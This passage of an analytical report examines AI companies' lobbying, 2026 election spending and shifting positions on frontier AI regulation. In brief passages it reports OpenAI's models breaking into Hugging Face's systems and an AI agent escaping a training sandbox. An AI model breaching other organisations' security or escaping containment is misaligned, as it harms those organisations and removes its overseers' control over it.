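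Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safety measures the company would take as its models became more capable. One expert told Wei and colleagues that voluntary announcements of this kind "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, and California later required large developers to publish safety plans. A company might publish such a policy and urge legislators to copy it because it wanted the whole industry to be more careful, or because it wanted a law it already complied with. Proof that the policy had shaped California's law would show that Anthropic had influence, but not which motive it had.

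## Lobbying and election spending

Endorsing a bill costs a company almost nothing, so a payment of several million dollars is better evidence that it wants the bill to pass. The 2026 midterm elections provided a lot of evidence of this kind. Some of the spending came from AI companies, and some came from executives, employees and investors using their own money.

In the US, a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but it can't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can also take part in politics, and it can keep its donors secret. An ordinary company PAC collects limited contributions from employees and can pass them on to candidates.

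### Who funds the election groups

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. It advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One arm, Think Big, supports or attacks Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of election filings, the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Four people gave $75 million of the money raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

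The network claims to have raised much more, over $140 million across all its groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (April 2026). That figure may include gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors. It may also include pledges that never arrived.

The main opponent of Leading the Future is Public First Action, a nonprofit with three super PACs. Its priorities include making AI companies more open to public scrutiny and preserving state laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The other donors are mostly unknown.

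Meta funds its own political committees. The only detailed figures come from an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which lists $65 million in two of them that had spent nothing. Two smaller committees worked on state races in Texas and Illinois. Meta's choice of state races suggests that it mainly wants to influence state laws, which fits its record of opposing state bills.

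| Network | Main known funders | Raised | Spent on elections | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50m; the Brockmans, $25m | $80.8m in filings; claims over $140m | $37.6m | Light rules; federal preemption |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, $40m (barred from election use); Anthropic employees, about $3m | Over $80m by June 2026, by its own count | $23.3m | Safety rules; no preemption without a strong federal standard |
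| Meta's committees | Meta | At least $65m | $1.9m by mid-2026 | Probably lighter state rules |

Meta's unspent $65 million is weaker evidence than money it has already spent, because Meta could still keep it. But legislators who know about the money may avoid offending Meta, so the company could benefit without buying any advertisements.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up gifts from both camps and finds that AI developers and a few rich individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, "in an open effort to elect candidates". The centre, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, has good reason to worry about the total, but that figure combines company and personal money. The quoted description is also wrong for Anthropic's gifts, which can't be spent on elections.

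### OpenAI and its president

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had never donated to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. The super PACs' filings are consistent with this. OpenAI also wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

The separation between OpenAI and Leading the Future is not entirely clear. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, advised on setting up Leading the Future, and OpenAI admits that he was consulted. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also quotes a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this.

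Leamer may have been thinking of Brockman's money as OpenAI's. His group doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't check this. OpenAI's claim that it gave the network no "support" is harder to accept, since one of its senior executives helped plan the network.

The super PAC Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million. They never gave the second half, and in June Brockman told OpenAI employees that he had no plans to give more. In his message, quoted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he regretted that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The pressure on him came partly from colleagues, some of whom saw his gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

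Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter rules for frontier developers (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The title of Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggests that many people had assumed otherwise.

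The restriction matters less than it seems, because a group that receives money for its educational work can spend more of its other money on elections. Still, Public First Action probably didn't need Anthropic's help to pay for its campaigns. By the end of June it had raised at least $60 million from other donors, while Citation Needed counts $23.3 million in election spending by its super PACs. It is unclear how much of the other donors' money came with similar restrictions. Transformer asked the group what share could go to elections, and it didn't answer.

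Anthropic's leaders and employees have donated money that can be spent on campaigns. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and five other Anthropic employees gave it more than $2 million in total, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. In April the company also set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC that gives to both parties and to which each employee can contribute up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). Transformer lists 384 contributions worth about $360,000.

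These payments match Anthropic's public position. In its July announcement, it again asked for outside evaluations and a government power to block dangerous releases. But $40 million is a small sum for Anthropic, which takes in that much revenue about every five and a half hours at its August 2026 pace.

### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The Democratic primary there drew more money from the AI industry than any other race.

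Leading the Future attacked Bores first, spending $1.1 million on advertisements and messages against him by February, and Public First Action's Democratic arm responded with $450,000 in his favour (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). According to Stan, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him by the primary on 23 June. Other totals for the two sides' combined spending range from $21.3 million, in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, to $27 million, in Fortune (2026).

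Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, counts this as a success for Leading the Future. The success was limited, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so AI spending alone can't explain the result.

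Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about setting an example. Sledge explains that AI super PACs copied the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. If the attack made other legislators afraid to sponsor AI bills, it could have been worth the money even with Lasher in Congress.

Transformer reports that Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, the law that had made Bores a target. The endorsement makes the campaign against him look even more like a warning to other legislators, although the network may also have changed its position. Leading the Future's nonprofit endorsed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, while another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The network's main donors no longer wanted quite the same thing, so its spending is not a reliable indicator of any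 one donor's views.

The race is also hard to explain by business models. Brockman and the Anthropic employees who gave to Public First work for large closed developers that would have faced much the same costs under the RAISE Act, yet they funded opposite sides. A cost advantage shared by both companies can't explain why these donors disagreed, although the comparison is imperfect because their gifts were personal and other donors paid for much of the campaign.

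### The November results

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Among competitive general election races, they spent the most in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either AI network in the closest races also lost.

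*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democrats' winning control of Congress partly to opposition to AI data centres. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Candidates supported by AI money may therefore have lost for reasons unrelated to frontier safety rules.

A super PAC can raise its success rate by supporting favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this effect in the record of Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Much of the money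 behind that side came from crypto, so the figure doesn't measure how well the AI groups did.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on a candidate who will win anyway can't change who sits in Congress, but it may earn goodwill. It is therefore better evidence that donors want access to lawmakers than that they want any particular rule.

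### Federal lobbying

Companies also pay lobbyists, clearly with their own money. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI a record $1.2 million. Nvidia spent $1.25 million and the software company Oracle $2 million. The growth rates Stan gives imply first-half totals of about $3.5 million for Anthropic and $2.2 million for OpenAI.

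Meta spent far more, at $5.99 million in the second quarter. That was 15% less than in the first quarter, which implies first-quarter spending of about $7 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's third-quarter spending at $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company. Meta's total for the three quarters was therefore about $19 million.

A company has to report how much it spent on lobbying and which subjects it lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much went to each subject. If one company spends $500,000 asking for mandatory audits and another spends $500,000 fighting them, their totals rise by the same amount. OpenAI and Anthropic listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so their totals don't show how much they spent on frontier AI regulation.

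Anthropic's lobbying spending grew 26% in the second quarter. A bigger push for safety rules could explain the increase, but so could the export controls that the government imposed on its best models in June, or the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. Federal totals also leave out lobbying in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, where state legislators wrote the frontier bills.

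### Why both hypotheses predict the payments

Suppose a company values a rule at B dollars after subtracting everything the rule would cost it. A donation of c dollars that raises the rule's chance of passing by Δp is worth making if

Δp × B > c

If the rules are worth $200 million to Anthropic, a $40 million donation makes sense when it raises their chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. The calculation is the same whether the $200 million is profit taken from rivals or the value of a lower risk of disaster. The donation, like lobbying, is therefore evidence of how much Anthropic wants the rules, but not of why it wants them.

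B could also include reputation. Anthropic announced both gifts, although Public First Action could have kept them secret. Openness about political money is good, but announcing the gifts also advertised Anthropic's concern for safety to customers and employees.

Even so, the payments count against the idea that Anthropic endorses safety bills only for show. A company that wanted the bills to fail would be foolish to give $40 million to a group promoting them, however small the sum was relative to its revenue.

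The gifts from OpenAI's employees are smaller but are better evidence of motive. The seven employees who funded Guardrails Alliance work for the same company as Brockman, who funded Leading the Future, so the company's business model can't explain why they chose opposite sides. Several of the seven study the risks of AI for a living, and a difference in beliefs is the most natural explanation for their opposing donations, though Brockman surely has more money at stake and seven people are a tiny share of OpenAI's staff.

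## Companies whose business or stance changed

A change in one company's position is easier to interpret than a disagreement between two companies, because the company's founders and culture can stay roughly the same while its position changes. Anthropic and Meta differ in dozens of ways, any of which could explain why they disagree about a bill. Fewer things can explain why OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and argued against government approval in 2025.

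A simple equation shows the logic:

stance = c + b × business + k × climate + e

Here c stands for the founders and culture, and "business" for how much a rule would help or hurt the company compared with its rivals. "Climate" covers whatever affects every developer at once, such as the government in power or new evidence about AI. The term e covers everything else, including a change of mind by the company's leaders. Subtracting an earlier year from a later one removes c:

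Δstance = b × Δbusiness + k × Δclimate + Δe

When a company's stance changes soon after its business does, and the political climate is steady, the change in business is probably the cause. It can't be the cause if the business stayed the same. Xcel Energy is close to an ideal example, because it came to support a renewable energy rule after discovering that the rule hurt its competitors. There is no example this clear in AI, because the political climate changed enormously between 2023 and 2026.

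### OpenAI's turn against licensing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In his milder written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to "consider" licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, along with testing before release and published results. OpenAI had just spent more than six months testing GPT-4 with outside experts, so it already did much of what he proposed.

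OpenAI also wanted an international authority for the most powerful systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposed body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deploy them. But OpenAI's leaders warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology, The Decoder reported.

The capture hypothesis predicts that a large closed developer will ask for licensing, as Altman did. But his request placed no burden on OpenAI while no licensing law was close to passing, and the company behaved differently when it faced actual legislation. It had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act in 2022, and in August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a licence.

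Altman openly broke with his earlier position on 8 May 2025, at a Senate hearing chaired by Ted Cruz. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) introduces the exchange as a rejection of rules that would make developers vet their own systems, but Cruz had asked about government approval, a narrower point. Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

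OpenAI sold access to closed models throughout these two years, so a change in openness can't explain the reversal, but foreign competition might. Altman argued that if rules held American companies back, people would use a better product from a company that wasn't subject to them. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January. As Kennard's model implies, an American licence would have benefited OpenAI less as Chinese models it didn't cover improved.

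Politics explains the reversal at least as well. In 2023 Altman testified before Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who later proposed a licensing regime themselves. In 2025 the chair of his hearing opened it by condemning European regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes", which had changed completely in two years.

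New evidence of danger is the least plausible cause of Altman's change in stance. AI models became far more capable between the two hearings, yet he asked for less regulation at the second.

### OpenAI's return to binding rules

OpenAI moved back towards supporting regulation in 2026, though it did not immediately return to supporting licensing. After President Trump signed an order in June asking companies to submit models for voluntary testing, Altman went to Washington to argue for more testing funds and against mandatory approval. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes his aim as "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them". OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law made the same distinction.

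| Date | OpenAI's position | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Licences or registration above a capability threshold | ChatGPT about six months old; senators interested in licensing |
| August 2024 | Against SB 1047 | California close to passing a strict law |
| May 2025 | Government approval would be "disastrous" | Republican control of Congress and the White House; stronger Chinese models |
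| April–July 2026 | For audits in Illinois and mandatory federal testing, but without a government veto | State laws in force or close to passing; federal testing of new models |
| September 2026 | For mandatory national rules and four more California bills | The July break-in at Hugging Face; the more capable Astra model |
| November 2026 | For shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | New warnings about AI that improves itself |

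The first part of this return fits the theory that companies accept a modest rule to avoid a stricter one. In May 2025 OpenAI could still hope that Congress would stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected that idea, and California and New York then passed their own laws. By April 2026 OpenAI was open to state-led rules, though it still wanted them to be uniform. On 15 July Lehane warned that "policy creep" would leave companies with a patchwork of state requirements.

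Eight weeks later he sounded quite different. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that making state laws consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors.
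- SB 1119 would protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic genes, or the machines that produce them, to follow federal screening standards.

SB 813 is the most revealing of the four, because a company that only wanted to stop states from adding requirements would have had no reason to endorse it. In July, Lehane said highly technical reviews belonged with federal experts. In September, he still preferred federal assessments but was willing to let California start building its own system.

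OpenAI risked little with these endorsements, since all four bills had already passed the legislature and it could no longer be blamed for helping them through or asked to accept stricter amendments. The endorsements still had some value because Governor Newsom had yet to sign the bills, and he had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage.

### What changed OpenAI's mind in 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could easily explain part of the change in OpenAI's stance between July and September, though it came too late to explain the company's openness to state rules in April or its blueprint in June. Lehane asked for a law requiring companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development or testing. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits that description, and OpenAI had more reason than most companies to expect such a duty to apply to it.

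Lehane gave another reason, writing that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". The company was about to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). This fits the belief hypothesis, which predicts that new evidence of risk will change a company's stance. But a company embarrassed by a break-in would also rather talk about capabilities than about its own security. The break-in and the jump in capabilities also overlap as causes, because a model that breaks into another company's systems is evidence of what models can do.

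OpenAI's account of its past positions isn't fully reliable. Lehane listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". But the company took no public stance on SB 53 while legislators were debating it, and it welcomed the RAISE Act only after the governor had signed it. Lehane also didn't identify the bills that OpenAI had reconsidered. OpenAI promises in its published principles to be transparent about when, how and why those principles change. If it did the same for its policy positions, its motives would be easier to judge.

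OpenAI's experience with government testing may also have mattered. In July Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models, though Smillie (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, notes that he didn't say what they were. In September he called the voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". Compulsory testing would therefore add little to OpenAI's costs and would prevent its rivals from skipping it, although other large developers also had testing agreements.

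Competition from open models doesn't explain the change well. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, between Lehane's two posts. If OpenAI had wanted regulation to protect it from such models, it would likely have asked for rules that burdened them. Instead, Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed.

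One of his requests could still hurt open-weight developers. He wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, which they cannot do once other people run the weights on their own machines. But most of his examples concerned training, testing and use inside the company, where an open-weight developer can monitor a model as well as any other developer.

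Public pressure rose throughout the year. In April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that a new OpenAI policy paper was "a real improvement" because it suggested audits and incident reporting. In the same interview, he criticised OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future. Some OpenAI employees shared that criticism.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. 吕 reports that by July it and Anthropic had both confidentially filed for stock market listings, with expected valuations close to $1 trillion. Such a company benefits from predictable laws and a reputation for responsibility. OpenAI's business therefore changed in 2026, even though its best models stayed closed, and investors' interests can't be ruled out as an explanation for its stance. OpenAI's record is evidence against the narrower explanation that selling access to closed models commits a company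 to one view of regulation, since OpenAI was selling that access when it asked for licences, when it rejected government approval, and when it endorsed audits.

### The November 2026 proposal for limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

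They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token based on the tokens before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each one 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ".

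Under the proposal, as under Altman's 2023 licensing plan, a lab would have to show that it was safe before going further. But the 2023 plan's agency could have refused a license, while the November post doesn't specify who would check compliance, what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have elsewhere called for a stronger institution, an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

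Whether the limits would help OpenAI against its rivals depends on whom they cover. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites a June estimate by Epoch AI that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the limits held back only the leading closed labs, open models could catch up within months, and OpenAI would lose much of the advantage it sells. If they covered every developer, they could protect today's leaders from being overtaken. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That could be much harder for open-weight developers to meet if it includes monitoring how customers use a model.

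The proposal alone is weak evidence of what OpenAI believes, because OpenAI gave up nothing by publishing it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies responsible for it. OpenAI answers that a cautious lab needs shared rules to avoid falling behind. That is reasonable, since a lab could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone.

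OpenAI says it has paused on its own once, in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. If it lost much ground to competitors, the pause is much better evidence of its concern than the proposal is. But a company that has just lost control of an agent has ordinary security and legal reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

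Landymore also points out that Dario Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on AI development hours before OpenAI's post. Rivalry over which company looks more responsible may have affected the post's timing, but it probably didn't produce the idea, because Pachocki had suggested shared limits the week before.

### Meta's closed model

Meta should be a more direct test of whether openness affects a company's stance, because it changed what it released. On 8 April 2026, it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Fortune (2026) called the model "even more proprietary" than rivals' paid ones, because Meta used it mainly in its own products and offered API access only to selected partners.

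Complying with frontier safety rules should have been cheaper for Meta with a closed model, because it now kept control of the model after release. If Meta had opposed safety bills mainly because of the cost of controlling open weights, its opposition should have weakened. Meta should also have had less reason to defend open weights.

Neither change is visible. Meta's trade association opposed Illinois's SB 315, which legislators were still considering in April. In July Meta was among the first companies to sign the open-weights letter, and 吕 reports that Mark Zuckerberg praised open source for preventing the concentration of power. Meta also agreed that month to sign the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, but the code did not address open weights or catastrophic risks.

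Meta then partly reversed course. In August, Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* that the company planned to release weights again and to launch another model, Muse Glimmer. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. This open release came just over six months after Meta's first closed launch.

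*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its internal risk framework. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) adds that licence terms restrict the weights and that the model is weaker than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released three days earlier. AiSeek counts only Glimmer and Muse Spark Open as open models in the series, so Meta's strongest model was evidently still closed. Meta's policy now resembles those of OpenAI and Google, which release the weights of models weaker than their best.

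Six months without a change in stance is only weak evidence against the economic explanation. Suppose that a company whose stance followed its costs would have a 50% chance of softening its opposition within six months, and that any other company would have a 10% chance. Seeing no change then multiplies the odds in favour of the economic explanation by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, which would lower its probability from 50% to about 36%.

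Even that modest shift may not reflect Meta's own position. Meta made no statement of its own on SB 315, and its association may have settled its view before Muse Spark existed or may have been speaking mainly for other members. Meta's business also changed less than its release policy did. The company still earned its money from advertising, and it said at Muse Spark's launch that it hoped to open later versions. If it expects to release weights again, it has good reason to keep opposing rules that would make doing so expensive.

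A better test would be a bill that Meta addressed in its own name while it offered both closed and open-weight models. If Meta accepted strict duties for Muse Wonder but opposed the same duties for Muse Spark Open, the difficulty of controlling released weights would be a convincing explanation. If it opposed the duties for both models, that would suggest a more general wish to avoid regulation.

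### Microsoft, from licences to open weights

Microsoft's position moved further than Meta's, and its business changed as well. In May 2023 it proposed a new federal agency and licences for both the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them, as Fortune (2023) reported. Developers would have had to "know one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content", much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. Fortune noted fears that large companies would shape such a system for their own benefit.

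Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a powerful model to an aeroplane or a bus, which must pass a safety review before carrying passengers. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* quoted him as saying such a model "probably should get a licence". In September 2023, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* endorsed Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which included licensing by an independent oversight body.

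The capture hypothesis fits this period well. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and Altman testified that OpenAI didn't share the weights of its most powerful models with anyone else. Microsoft also owned the kind of large, well-staffed data centres that could most easily meet licensing requirements.

By July 2026 Microsoft was helping to lead the defence of open weights. Willison writes that it "shepherded" the open-weights letter, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly called open models essential to a healthy AI ecosystem. By then Microsoft had invested in Anthropic and Mistral and developed its own models. It also continued to rent computers to customers who ran open models, and its cloud now offers Muse Spark Open, for example. With these wider interests, Microsoft would no longer clearly have benefited from a rule that favoured OpenAI over everyone else.

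But the order of events weakens this explanation. Microsoft opposed SB 1047 in 2024, even though the bill included customer checks like those Microsoft had recommended a year earlier. The company may have objected to other parts of the bill, or wanted such rules only from Congress. At Cruz's hearing in May 2025, Smith agreed with Altman and warned senators to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states.

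Microsoft and OpenAI both called for AI licensing in the same month of 2023 and argued against government approval at the same hearing two years later. Microsoft was spreading its investments, while OpenAI was still selling closed models. Because their positions changed together despite their different businesses, a shared cause such as the change of government is more likely than a separate commercial reason for each. Microsoft's wider investments may better explain why it then organised the open-weights letter, which OpenAI signed only after publication.

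## Evidence on risk beliefs and safety identity

OpenAI changed its position on licensing while selling the same kind of product, so business models don't fully explain developers' positions on regulation. Leaders' beliefs about AI risk may explain more of them. If so, leaders' public warnings should predict their companies' positions.

### Leaders' warnings and company records

In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Future of Life Institute lists the company leaders who signed it and quotes their remarks about catastrophe since 2014. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute's reviewers include several prominent people who worry about advanced AI. Their views could affect the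 grades they give companies, but matter less for the quotations, which anyone can check.

| Company | What its leaders have said | Record on frontier safety rules | Does belief fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%; he and three other leaders signed | Supported three of the four state bills | Yes |
| OpenAI | Altman signed in 2023 but sounded calmer by 2025 | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; supported the Illinois law in 2026 | Not in 2024 |
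| Google | Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed; Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk "could be missing out" | Opposed SB 1047, and later bills through associations | Depends on whose beliefs count |
| Microsoft | Its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed | Opposed SB 1047 | Poorly |
| Meta before 2026 | Zuckerberg called AI deception a "longer-term theoretical" risk | Opposed SB 1047, and later bills through associations | Yes |
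| xAI | Musk gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad"; two co-founders signed | Musk backed SB 1047; the company has since said little | Partly |
| Mistral | Mensch says warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics" | Lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, then signed its code | Mostly |

A missing signature is weaker evidence of risk beliefs than a signature. The institute names no leader of Mistral among the signatories, but Mistral had only just been founded when the statement appeared. Mensch's later remarks are better evidence. In 2024 he dismissed the pursuit of human-level AI as an attempt to create God and added that, as an atheist, he didn't believe in it.

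One signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran Stability AI, which is best known for releasing the weights of its image generator. A leader can apparently fear extinction and still release model weights.

Six of these companies took a public position on SB 1047, so we can roughly compare belief and business model as predictors. The table below shows how well four simple rules predict those positions.

| Rule | Correct out of six | Wrong about |
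|---|---|---|
| Companies that mainly develop closed models support the bill | 4 | OpenAI, Google |
| Companies support it if any senior leader has warned of catastrophe | 3 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
| Companies support it if the head of the whole company has warned of catastrophe | 5 | OpenAI |
| Every company opposes it | 4 | Anthropic, xAI |

Belief predicts a company's position less accurately than business model does if signatures from senior staff count, but more accurately if only the head of the company counts. The two definitions differ on Google and Microsoft, where senior researchers and technologists signed the statement but Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, are not among its prominent signatories. Counting only the head of the company is reasonable, since Hassabis doesn't set Google's lobbying policy, and the institute's reviewers noticed the same split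 between his public messages and Google's political behavior. But that definition gets five out of six positions right, only one more than guessing that everyone would oppose the bill, and it is easy to choose the better definition after seeing the answers.

OpenAI is the hard case under either definition, because Altman had signed the statement and also controlled the company's policy.

### Warnings from before there was a product

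Leaders who warn about AI while selling it may be trying to advertise how powerful it is or to build support for rules that would help their company. Warnings made before a company had anything to sell are less open to that suspicion.

In 2015, Altman said that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world and published a blog post on why people should fear machine intelligence. OpenAI had no product then, so these remarks are hard to see as a plan to burden competitors. They suggest that his fear was real, at least at the time. If it was, it still didn't lead to support for a strict law in 2024.

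Altman may have become less afraid of AI. In 2023 he still described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would be "impressive but manageable". He also went from supporting licences to warning that government approval would be disastrous. The belief hypothesis predicts that tone and policy will move together, but so does the simpler explanation that OpenAI's growing business made him less willing to dwell on danger.

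Musk has been more consistent. In 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. In 2024, while running xAI, he supported SB 1047, again citing the risk to the public (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). His 2014 warning is much better evidence of belief than his recent ones. In 2026, for example, he told jurors during his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all", when frightening people about AI might have helped him against a rival.

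Musk's beliefs don't seem to have spread through xAI. The institute found the company "largely silent on most policy questions", apart from Musk's own support for SB 1047. A founder's fear may therefore predict his personal endorsements better than his company's routine conduct.

Anthropic's origins should be the most useful evidence, because its founders left OpenAI to start it. OpenAI was already selling access to a closed model, so a disagreement over open weights is unlikely to have caused the split. In 2025, Amodei wrote that he and his co-founders had started the company so that AI would bring people progress and not danger. But he wrote this more than four years after the founding, in the statement that answered accusations of regulatory capture, so it is weak evidence of what the founders thought in 2021. In 2023, he warned Congress that AI could help people create biological weapons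 within two or three years. Anthropic had little revenue to protect at the time, though it was already selling Claude.

### Employees who disagreed with their employers

Employees of one company share its business model, so whether it sells closed or open models can't explain disagreements among them. In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. Three of the four companies opposed the bill. The employees wrote that the most powerful models might soon help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers.

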